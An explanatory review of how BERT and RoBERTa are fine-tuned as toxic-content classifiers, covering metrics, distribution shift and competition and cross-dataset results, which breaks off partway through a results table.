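# BERT and RoBERTa as toxic-content classifiers: test-set gains and performance under distribution shift

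## How a language model is turned into a toxicity classifier and scored

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text, usually an online comment, is to be toxic, meaning rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use these scores to hide comments or queue them for a human moderator. Since late 2018, most researchers have built their classifiers on ready-made language models. Two common ones are BERT, released by Google in October 2018, and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT released by Facebook and the University of Washington in July 2019. Both are encoders, which are neural networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and, unlike the models behind chatbots, do not write text. They are small by today's standards, but researchers still use them to classify toxicity. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained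 and tested classifiers built on both.

Researchers first pre-train the network on a very large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of comments that people have marked as toxic or not. They test the classifier on comments from the same set that they kept out of training. This test does not show whether the classifier does as well on comments from elsewhere, which is harder to establish.

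### Toxic, offensive and hateful

People label the comments, and the questions they answer differ between datasets. One of the most used datasets is Civil Comments, which has about 1.8 million comments from a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit, ran a public competition on it. In this dataset, toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave the discussion. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports that up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. A comment's score is the share of annotators who chose either of the two toxic options, and a comment counts as toxic if its score is at least one half.

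That cut-off discards information about how many annotators objected. A comment that five in ten annotators object to counts as toxic, but one that four in ten object to gets the same non-toxic label as a comment nobody objected to. The convention is still in use. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) applies the same cut-off to the same data, which labels about 8% of the comments toxic.

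Hate speech is narrower. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, define it as speech that attacks or promotes hate towards a group, or a member of one, because of an aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. By this definition, "You are an idiot" is rude but not hateful, while a calm statement that people of some religion do not deserve to live here is hateful even without a swear word. Researchers use "offensive" and "abusive" as loose umbrella terms that fall between the two. Both cover strong rudeness, and "abusive" adds an intent to harm. Yin and Zubiaga note that people disagree more about what counts as hate speech than about what counts as offensive. Some of that disagreement is hard to remove because the answer can depend on who is speaking. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives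 the example of "queer", which outsiders have used as an insult and some of the people it targeted have reclaimed. An annotator who has only the text may be unable to tell which use it is.

### From a comment to a score

The first step splits the comment into pieces called tokens. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still miss names, slang and typing errors, so BERT and RoBERTa use subwords. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) describes the basic method, byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the result to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "t" and "h" often stand together, "th" becomes a piece, and "the" may follow. BERT uses a variant called WordPiece, with a vocabulary of 30,000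 pieces. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), WordPiece prefers merges that raise the probability a simple language model assigns to the text, instead of simply merging the most frequent pair.

To split a new word, WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with what remains. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, give the example "johanson", which may become "johan" and "##son", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. If some remainder matches nothing, WordPiece replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" marker. RoBERTa's 50,000 pieces build on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can encode any string without an unknown marker. With either scheme, a misspelled insult can break into fragments that have little to do with the original word.

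Each piece then becomes a vector. In BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers and is the sum of three others: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the text, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two passages (a toxicity classifier normally has only one). The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a set of weights for each piece over all the pieces in the text, and uses them to mix information from those pieces into that piece's vector. Each layer computes 12 such sets per piece in parallel, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Because the weights cover the pieces both before and after a word, the last layer's vector for "sick" in "sick children need help" differs from the one in "you people are sick", although both started with the same vector for the word itself.

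BERT also puts a special marker in front of every text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector goes through the same layers and gathers information from the whole comment. The classifier uses this one vector, call it $C$, and ignores the rest. A linear layer multiplies $C$ by a row of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$, which gives a raw score $z_k = w_k \cdot C$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

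$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 1.2 for toxic and −0.8 for non-toxic, the probability of toxic is 0.88. With only two labels, the calculation reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, applied to the difference between the scores, here 2.0. Some datasets have several labels. Civil Comments, for example, has separate scores for threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on identity, among others. One comment can be both a threat and an insult, so each label usually gets its own sigmoid, and the probabilities need not add up to one.

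The classifier outputs a number, so someone has to pick a threshold, often 0.5, above which the system flags the comment.

### Pre-training on hidden words

An untrained network of this design would give arbitrary answers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained theirs on about 3.3 billion words of English from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding words and having it predict them from the words on either side. Filling the gap in "the waiter was rude and never ___ us a menu" takes some grammar and some knowledge of what waiters do. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer.

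The procedure picks 15% of the pieces at random, which is 30 in a text of 200. It replaces 24 of them with a marker for "hidden", swaps 3 for random pieces and leaves 3 unchanged, and the network has to predict the original piece in all 30 places. Six places go without the marker because it never appears in real comments, and a network that had only made predictions at the marker would be poorly prepared for text without it. BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, in which it received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first or came from somewhere else, with each equally likely.

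RoBERTa keeps BERT's design and changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, argued that BERT had not been trained for long enough. They increased the amount of text from 16 to over 160 gigabytes. BERT was trained for a million steps with 256 sequences in each. Their longest run took half as many steps with about 8,000 sequences in each, so it processed roughly sixteen times as many sequences. They dropped next-sentence prediction after finding that the model did as well or slightly better without it, contrary to what the BERT paper had reported. They also chose new words to hide each time a text was repeated, whereas BERT had reused a fixed set of patterns. It is not entirely clear which of these changes matters most, and Liu and colleagues say that their experiments do not separate the effect of more text from the effect of more varied text.

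Neither BERT nor RoBERTa was trained mainly on the kind of writing that a toxicity classifier has to judge. RoBERTa added news articles, story-like passages, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but not the Reddit comments about those pages. Most of this added text is carefully written prose.

### Fine-tuning on labelled comments

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, adds the linear layer with random weights, and trains everything together on labelled comments. For a comment with label $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and predicted probability $p$ of toxic, the quantity to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

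$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given comment. If the comment in the example above is labelled toxic, the prediction of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13. If it is labelled non-toxic, the same prediction gives a loss of 2.13, because the loss grows with the model's confidence in the wrong label. Training makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. For their own classification tasks, Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times, in batches of 32. They reported that reproducing any result in their paper from the pre-trained model took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

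Pre-training should help with fine-tuning because labelled comments take a lot of work to produce. Several people have to read each one, and toxic examples are rare. Ten thousand comments at 8% toxic contain only 800 toxic ones, and those have to cover threats, slurs, sarcasm and plain insults. An untrained network would have to learn English as well as toxicity from these comments. A pre-trained network needs very few new weights. For two labels and vectors of 768 numbers, the added layer has 1,536, compared with the 110 million already in BERT-base. Devlin and colleagues suggest that this is why even large models can do well on small datasets. Pre-training also tends to give similar vectors to words that fit into many of the same gaps, such as "moron" and "imbecile", so a classifier whose labelled data includes only "moron" has a fair chance of classifying "imbecile" correctly.

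Pre-training does not teach the network what a particular group of annotators counted as toxic, so it can learn this only from their labels. Devlin and colleagues also found that, even after pre-training, fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on a separate validation set.

### Accuracy and the measures that correct it

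Accuracy, the share of comments that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure for toxicity because most comments are not toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used a sample of 7,400 comments with a natural mix, of which 583 (7.9%) were toxic. A program that flagged nothing would label the other 6,817 correctly and score 92.1%.

The better measures start from a confusion matrix, a table of the right and wrong answers of each kind. Here is an invented one for 1,000 comments with the same share of toxic ones:

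| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 30 | 891 | 921 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (60 + 891) / 1,000, or 95.1%, only three points above the program that flags nothing. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 60 / 90, or 67%. Recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, is 60 / 79, or 76%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is low whenever either of them is low. F1 is 0.71 for the toxic class and 0.97 for the non-toxic class, and the plain average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.84. Each class counts equally in that average, however rare it is, so the program that flags nothing has a macro-F1 of only 0.48.

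All these figures depend on the threshold, but two other measures depend only on how the classifier ranks comments. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. For example, if two toxic comments score 0.8 and 0.4 and three non-toxic ones score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5.

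Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against recall. It is calculated by going down the ranked list, recording the precision at each toxic comment, and averaging those values. In the same example, the toxic comments rank second and third, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so the average is 0.58. Random guessing gives a value equal to the prevalence, the share of toxic texts among all texts, so an average precision of 0.3 is weak if 30% of the texts are toxic and strong if 1% are. ROC AUC does not change with prevalence in this way, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it can be high even when most of the comments a moderator receives are false alarms. A good ranking also does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on one dataset will suit another.

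Another measure, worst-group accuracy, is a classifier's accuracy on the group of comments where it does worst. If a classifier is right on 95% of comments that mention no identity group and 80% of those that mention Muslims, and no other group does worse, its worst-group accuracy is 80%. Its overall accuracy could still be close to 95%, because comments that mention Muslims are a small part of the total.

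### What a held-out score assumes

Researchers usually get their test data by splitting one dataset at random. For example, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* uses 80% of 200,000 Civil Comments for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for testing. The score on the test portion is a held-out score. Testing on separate comments helps prevent a classifier from scoring well merely by memorising its training comments. But using the score to estimate future performance assumes that the training data, the test data and the data the classifier later receives all come from the same distribution, as Yin and Zubiaga explain.

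Let $x$ be a comment, $y$ its label and $p(x,y)$ the frequency of each combination in the training data. Distribution shift means that the combinations occur with different frequencies, $q(x,y)$, where the classifier is used. Taken literally, this definition is too broad to be useful because, as Michel points out, it even covers the case where every label is reversed, which no classifier could be expected to handle. It is more useful to specify which part of the distribution changes.

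Sometimes only the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, describes wildlife researchers who train an animal recogniser on photographs from some cameras and then use it with new ones. The background and light change, but a photograph of a deer should still be labelled as a deer. For toxicity, the equivalent of a new camera might be another website with its own topics and slang. One statistical correction weights each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the distribution of inputs in the new setting, so that examples typical of that setting count for more. This doesn't help with kinds of comments that never occurred in training, because there are no examples of them to weight.

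The proportion of toxic comments can also change while the comments within each class look the same as before. This change in $p(y)$ is called label shift. For example, a cough sounds much the same in January and July, but flu is less common in July, so a doctor who diagnosed it as readily then would diagnose it too often. Similarly, when toxic comments become rarer, precision falls even if the classifier's accuracy on each class is unchanged.

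In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same comment may have a different correct label. Michel's example is two professional translators who follow different conventions, so that one would accept a translation that looks wrong to the other. With comments, the cause may be new annotator instructions or a word whose meaning has changed. All these shifts violate the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Current surveys still start from that assumption, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts its failures into the same categories of covariate, label and concept shift.

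The mix of groups can also change between training and use. A spelling checker developed on mostly American text with a little British text may have excellent average accuracy but do poorly at a British newspaper. The training data are a blend $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i(x,y)$ of several groups, and the new setting blends the same groups in other proportions $\beta_i$. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift and distinguish it from the case of a wholly new group, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Worst-group accuracy is a good measure for subpopulation shift because a classifier that does acceptably on every group will do acceptably on any blend of them.

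Finally, some people deliberately alter their text to evade a classifier. Spammers have long replaced letters with digits so that filters miss a word. Yin and Zubiaga describe people who post hate speech doing the same, and also using code words such as "Skype", "Google" and "banana" in place of slurs. Michel classifies this as "local" shift, meaning that the new data can be produced by altering individual texts. It is hard to handle because the writer can respond to the classifier and keep trying until some version gets through.

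Real shifts usually involve more than one kind of change. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* trains on Civil Comments and tests on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. The source of the text changes, and the share of positive examples rises from 8% to 31%. The labels also change meaning, because only hate speech counts as positive in HateXplain. A post that is merely rude would be positive in training but negative in the test. If a score drops in a comparison like this, the drop alone does not show which change caused it.

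The distance between two sets of comments is also hard to measure. Michel describes one method, which trains a second classifier to tell which set a text came from. If this classifier's lowest error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. This distance can help predict a drop in performance, but the classifier might tell two websites apart by their formatting alone, which should have no bearing on toxicity.

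Shortcuts are a large part of why a modest shift can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognised cows well on grass but failed when the cows appeared elsewhere, because the classifiers had learned to use grass as part of the evidence for "cow". The training objective does not prevent this, since any feature that lowers the loss will do. A random split also puts cows on grass in the test set, so a classifier that relies on grass still scores well and the held-out test does not expose the problem. Geirhos and colleagues add that simply collecting much more data does not remove the opportunities for such shortcuts.

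In comments, the name of an identity group can be a misleading cue. If the training comments that contain "gay" are toxic more often than the rest, the classifier learns to treat the word as evidence of toxicity and scores "I am gay" too high. Pre-training may not protect against this. It represents related words similarly, which lets a classifier apply what it has learned about "moron" to "imbecile", but could also let it extend a false association from one group's name to another's.

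## OffensEval and the Jigsaw challenges: how much pre-training raised test scores

Competitions are convenient for measuring the effect of pre-training because every team gets the same training data and the organisers score every entry on the same hidden test set. OffensEval, a competition on offensive tweets, ran in 2019, a few months after BERT came out. A Jigsaw competition on Wikipedia comments closed in 2018, before BERT's release. BERT dominated OffensEval, but a later BERT classifier scored slightly below the best Jigsaw entry, so the two results seem to conflict.

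### OffensEval 2019

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) organised OffensEval and describe it in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*. Teams had 13,240 labelled tweets for training, and the test set had 860, of which 240 were offensive. In sub-task A, which drew 104 teams, systems classified each tweet as offensive or not. Insults, threats and any swearing counted as offensive, even swearing aimed at nobody. The official measure was macro-F1.

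Seven of the top ten teams used BERT. The winners trained BERT-base with its default settings, cut tweets off at 64 tokens, went through the training data twice and scored 0.829. The organisers also gave scores for three older kinds of model. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by a boundary between their features, scored 0.690. A BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions, scored 0.750. A convolutional network (CNN), which responds to short runs of neighbouring words, scored 0.800. Labelling every tweet non-offensive would have scored 0.42.

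So BERT's lead was 14 points or 3 points (a point being 0.01), depending on which older model one picks. Some of that could be luck, since 860 tweets is a small test. In the third-placed entry, which Zhu, Tian and Kübler (2019), in *UM-IU@LING at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, describe, BERT-base labelled 85.7% of the test tweets correctly. The standard error of that figure, meaning the typical size of the error that comes from which tweets happened to be in the test, is

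$$\sqrt{\frac{0.857 \times 0.143}{860}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. Macro-F1 is a little noisier, with a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, because half of it depends on the 240 offensive tweets. For the difference between two systems, the standard error is $1.5\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Two systems that face the same tweets tend to fail on many of the same ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the standard error of the difference is again 1.5 points, and a gap needs to reach about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

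By that standard, BERT clearly beat the organisers' SVM and BiLSTM, but its 2.9-point lead over the CNN is borderline. The winner's 1.4-point lead over the second team could easily be due to chance, and so could the order of the second to sixth teams, which were less than a point apart.

Luck probably also raised the winning score, since it was the highest of 104 noisy scores. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned ordinary BERT on the same data five times and got an average of 0.803, with a standard deviation of 0.006, which is only 0.003 above the organisers' CNN. The CNN's figure is a single score and may have been lucky too, but on this evidence a typical BERT run did not do much better than a good CNN.

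The SVM looks like a weak baseline. Zhu and colleagues built an SVM that used short character strings as features, and on the roughly 320 trial tweets released before the competition, it scored 0.827 against 0.839 for BERT. Its accuracy was slightly higher than BERT's. The trial set is too small to show that the two were equal, but the result is hard to reconcile with a true gap of 14 points.

The older models also had some pre-training. The best entry without BERT, which scored about 0.81, combined convolutional and recurrent networks that started from word vectors learned from unlabelled tweets. Such vectors are a limited form of pre-training, because each word keeps the same vector in every sentence. At least near the top of the rankings, the competition therefore measured the benefit of pre-training a whole network over pre-training only its word vectors.

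In sub-task B, teams decided whether an offensive tweet was aimed at someone. The winning team, which had come 76th in sub-task A, used a keyword filter and hand-written rules and scored 0.755. The team that had won sub-task A with BERT came fourth, with 0.716. However, only 27 of the 240 test tweets in sub-task B were untargeted, and half the score depended on that class, so a few tweets could have changed the ranking.

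### Higher scores on an easier test in 2020

The best score on the same sub-task the next year was 0.920, nine points higher. The second and third teams scored 0.920 and 0.919. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, suggest that the new training set of over nine million tweets helped. The organisers had labelled these tweets automatically with classifiers trained on the 2019 data.

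The winning team's own results, however, imply that most of the rise came from the change of test set. In *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020) ignored the new labels and fine-tuned on the 2019 tweets alone, reasoning that labels derived from those tweets could not contain more information than the tweets themselves. On the new test set, BERT-base scored 0.910 and RoBERTa-large, the larger of the two standard versions of RoBERTa, scored 0.920. BERT-base had averaged about 0.80 on the old test set after training on much the same tweets.

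The way the organisers built the test set probably explains why it was easier. They chose the tweets using their automatic labelling process, which included a BERT classifier. People then checked the tweets it had marked offensive, but 2,500 of the roughly 2,800 non-offensive tweets kept their automatic labels without a human check. A tweet that confuses this kind of classifier was less likely to be chosen and labelled correctly, and BERT was scored partly against labels from another BERT. The 2020 scores therefore can't be read as progress on the 2019 ones.

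### The Jigsaw challenges

Jigsaw's first competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, attracted 4,551 teams, according to *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Entrants scored each Wikipedia comment separately on six labels (toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate), and the final score was the average ROC AUC over the six. The best entry reached 0.98856. Two years later, a single pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT-base scored 0.98636, or 0.2 percentage points lower, according to Hanu in *Detoxify*, a free software library that the company Unitary released in 2020.

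This comparison can't show much improvement, because a perfect classifier would have scored only 1.1 points higher than the 2018 winner. ROC AUC measures how often a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, and most pairs are easy because the toxic comment contains an obvious insult and the other is about something like the layout of an article. Even a classifier that crudely reacts to rude words gets most pairs right. Detoxify's models still rely partly on such words. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%, which falls to 0.05% without the word "stupid".

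A classifier with an AUC near 1 can still make many mistakes. *A Comparative Study of Using Pre-trained Language Models for Toxic Comment Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) reports that about 0.3% of the comments in this dataset are threats. Suppose that a classifier has an AUC of 0.98856 for threats and ranks 100,000 comments, 300 of them threats. On average, each threat would have about 1,140 non-threats ranked above it. With Detoxify's AUC of 0.98636, the number would be about 1,360. A moderator working down the list would notice the 220 extra comments, even though the AUCs differ by only 0.002. F1 leaves much more room for improvement on the same data. In the same study, BERT got a macro-F1 of 0.64 over the six labels.

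The other problem is that the 2018 winner was an ensemble, as Hanu points out, which means that it averaged the predictions of several models. Averaging usually helps because models make somewhat different mistakes. Jigsaw's second competition, in 2019, gives a rough idea of how much. It used Civil Comments, and its scoring was meant to penalise models that treat the name of an identity group as a sign of toxicity. For each group the organisers calculated three extra AUCs:

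- one on comments that mention the group
- one on non-toxic comments that mention it and toxic comments that do not
- one on toxic comments that mention it and non-toxic comments that do not

The 2019 Jigsaw challenge combined these measures with the overall AUC. The winning ensemble scored 0.947, and Detoxify's single RoBERTa scored 0.936. Pre-trained models were available to everyone by then, and Unitary found that the best ones for its Detoxify library were those that top entrants had already recommended. The 1.1-point gap is therefore probably mostly due to using one model instead of an ensemble. The 2018 challenge used a different measure, so the gap there may not be the same size, but if averaging models added even a quarter as much, a single BERT would have beaten a single older model. The 2018 result is compatible with a useful gain from pre-training but doesn't show how large it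 was.

### Adding layers, or adding more pre-training

Once BERT was the standard starting point, some researchers tried to improve it by replacing the linear output layer with a more complex one, such as a CNN or a BiLSTM. Zhao and colleagues compared all three output layers on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM, a similar model pre-trained on more than one language. Their four datasets ranged in size from 15,000 Facebook posts to 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

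The linear layer had the best macro-F1 in every case. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa scored 0.65 with a linear layer, 0.54 with a BiLSTM and 0.47 with a CNN. All the models were trained with the same settings, which may not have suited the more complex layers. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that the pre-trained layers do nearly all the useful processing, and that a large new network with random weights mainly adds more parameters to train on the same few labels. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa was consistently better. With linear layers, BERT had the higher macro-F1 on the two smaller datasets and RoBERTa on the two larger ones.

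The other idea was to pre-train on text closer to what the classifier will see than BERT's books and Wikipedia articles. Researchers can train an existing model further on predicting hidden words in tweets or abusive posts before fine-tuning it on labels. They can also pre-train a model on such text from the start, as with BERTweet, which was trained on English tweets.

HateBERT is the best-known example of continued pre-training for abusive language. Caselli and colleagues further trained BERT-base on about 1.5 million Reddit messages from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This took 18 days on one graphics processor and clearly changed the model's predictions. For the gap in "Women are ___", BERT's top three predictions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults.

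The effect on classification was more modest. On OffensEval 2019, macro-F1 rose from 0.803 to 0.809, which is within the variation between runs. The gain was larger on AbusEval, from 0.727 to 0.765. AbusEval uses the same tweets with stricter labels that exclude swearing at nobody in particular. A plausible reason for the larger gain is that many OffensEval labels can be predicted from swear words alone, which BERT has already learned, whereas AbusEval labels depend more on how people use those words. On HatEval, a set of tweets labelled for hatred of migrants or women, the score rose from 0.480 to 0.516, but both models were well below the 0.651 of the best entry in the original HatEval competition.

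Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. Wiedemann and colleagues continued RoBERTa-large's pre-training on 436,000 tweets, and its average score over ten runs rose from 0.919 to 0.921. Zhao and colleagues continued pre-training on only the comments in each training set, without their labels. On the Facebook posts, their smallest dataset, this raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 0.54 to as much as 0.61. On the Wikipedia comments, their largest, it lowered RoBERTa's score at all six training lengths they tried and BERT's at five of them. They suggest that a large labelled dataset already contains most of what the model could learn from the extra step, and that long extra training may erase some of what it learned before.

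Their most striking result is for a set of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, where BERT's macro-F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.82. Micro-F1, which pools the counts from all the classes so that common classes dominate, stayed at 0.87. This can happen if one of the four classes is tiny, because raising its F1 from 0 to 0.8 would add 0.2 to macro-F1 while changing very few predictions. That class is probably tweets that are both racist and sexist. I would not count this as an ordinary 20-point improvement.

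Gains of a point or less are also hard to separate from differences between laboratories. *Dictionary-Assisted Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports 0.768 for HateBERT on OffensEval data, averaged over ten runs, which is four points below Caselli and colleagues' figure for the same model. The data split or training settings may have differed. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports scores on the OffensEval tweets ranging from 0.737 to 0.795 for BERT and from 0.419 to 0.795 for HateBERT. A classifier that flags nothing scores 0.419, so fine-tuning had failed in that run.

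### Larger comparisons in 2025 and 2026

OffensEval's test set is too small, and Jigsaw's too saturated, to measure a gain of a few points well. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) used much more data in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, comparing 38 model set-ups on seven datasets of up to 451,709 posts. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. They also tuned the older methods with some care. These included SVMs and CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, both working from weighted word counts.

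The table gives the percentage accuracy of RoBERTa and of the best older model on each dataset. Accuracy is a safer measure than F1 here because the F1 published for the first dataset appears to be for the non-hateful class.

| Dataset | Posts | RoBERTa | Best older model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 16,672 | 85.9 | 83.8 (random forest) | 2.1 |
| Impermium comments | 6,594 | 89.3 | 84.0 (attention network) | 5.3 |
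| Davidson tweets | 24,783 | 96.5 | 96.1 (CatBoost) | 0.4 |
| The three above combined | 48,049 | 91.5 | 88.6 (CatBoost) | 2.9 |
| Balanced, cleaned text | 160,500 | 86.5 | 83.5 (SVM) | 3.0 |
| Balanced, raw text | 267,388 | 91.9 | 88.7 (SVM) | 3.2 |
| Unbalanced, cleaned text | 451,709 | 90.7 | 88.3 (SVM) | 2.4 |

RoBERTa scores higher on every dataset, usually by 2 or 3 points. The gap is widest on the smallest dataset, where one would expect pre-training to matter most, but it doesn't shrink steadily as the datasets get larger. It nearly disappears on the Davidson tweets. Abusaqer and colleagues merged that dataset's "offensive" and "hate speech" labels, so 83% of the tweets count as hateful, and word counts seem to be enough to find them.

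A side result supports the idea that RoBERTa's advantage comes from what it learned about ordinary sentences. Cleaning the combined dataset, which included removing common words and special characters, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 91.5% to 89.4%. The SVM, which ignores most sentence structure, stayed at about 88.5%.

*Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) used an even larger collection, MetaHate, which merges 36 datasets into 1.2 million social media posts, about a fifth of them labelled as hate speech. An SVM scored an F1 of 0.838, a CNN 0.842, BERT 0.881 and RoBERTa 0.891. ELECTRA, an encoder pre-trained to spot which words in a text another network has replaced, scored highest at 0.898.

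These F1 scores are higher than most other measures in this literature would give. ELECTRA's confusion matrix shows 19,882 hateful posts correctly flagged, 3,393 missed and 8,215 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.77 for the hateful class alone. The published 0.898 matches an average that weights each class by its size, so it mostly reflects performance on the easy non-hateful majority. A classifier that flagged nothing would score about 0.70 on this measure. The accuracies, which are easier to compare with the table above, are 86.1% for the CNN, 88.8% for BERT and 89.5% for ELECTRA. The CNN trained for only one epoch and the pre-trained models for four, which may have somewhat exaggerated the gap.

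Pre-training did not guarantee a good result. Chapagain and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and its accuracy was 61.5%, below the 79% that flagging nothing would have achieved. The low score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of GPT-2.

*Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) used six newer multilingual encoders, without fine-tuning them, to turn each post into a vector, and trained only a CatBoost classifier on the vectors. The best English result was an accuracy of 77.2% and a ROC AUC of 0.859. Both scores are well below those in the table, but the posts are different, so the gap doesn't show how much fine-tuning the encoder would have added. None of these comparisons includes a large language model that classifies posts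 from written instructions, so they don't show whether one would beat a fine-tuned encoder on the same held-out data.

### How large the gain is

Pre-training seems to add about 3 points of accuracy on held-out data over a well-tuned older model, though the gain ranges from almost nothing to 5 points depending on the dataset. On the combined dataset of 48,049 posts, RoBERTa's error rate was 8.5%, compared with 11.4% for the older model, or about a quarter fewer errors. This gain is much smaller than the 14 points by which BERT beat the organisers' SVM in 2019. BERT and RoBERTa differed in accuracy by less than a point in both 2025 comparisons, so the choice between them matters less.

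## Training on one dataset and testing on another

A gain of about 3 points on held-out data matters less if it disappears on comments from another source. Researchers usually check this by training a classifier on one public dataset and testing it on another. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) did this with BERT on four datasets in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They also compared BERT with older models within each dataset, so the study shows both BERT's advantage and how much of its performance carries over to other datasets.

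### BERT's lead within each dataset

All four datasets consist of English tweets, chosen and labelled in different ways. Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and for terms about minorities, and labelled each tweet racist, sexist or neither. Davidson and colleagues searched for words from a list of hate terms and used the labels "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". Founta and colleagues filtered Twitter's live stream for negative wording and offensive words, and labelled tweets hateful, abusive, spam or normal. OLID, the dataset used in OffensEval, contains tweets labelled offensive or not offensive.

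Swamy and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Their SVM used weighted counts of words or character strings, with settings tuned for each dataset. The table gives macro-F1 on the original labels.

| Dataset | Tweets | Share with a toxic label | SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 11,112 | 26% | 0.570 | 0.584 |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 83% | 0.728 | 0.773 |
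| Founta | 99,996 | 32% | 0.659 | 0.696 |
| OLID | 14,100 | 33% | 0.707 | 0.774 |

BERT led by 1.4 to 6.7 points of macro-F1, or 1.1 to 3.9 points of accuracy, which agrees fairly well with the larger comparisons from 2025. BERT led a recurrent network with word vectors pre-trained on tweets by 1.7 to 5.3 points.

The scores for Waseem and Hovy are low because most of the racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter by the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the data, leaving only 17. BERT scored 0.584, almost exactly two-thirds of the 0.876 it scored after they merged the racist and sexist labels. This is what one would expect if BERT got none of the racist tweets right and did as well on the rest as it did with the merged labels.

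### The same classifiers on other datasets

To compare across datasets, Swamy and colleagues reduced each dataset's labels to two, toxic and not toxic. Each row of the next table is a BERT classifier trained on one dataset, and each column is a test set. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
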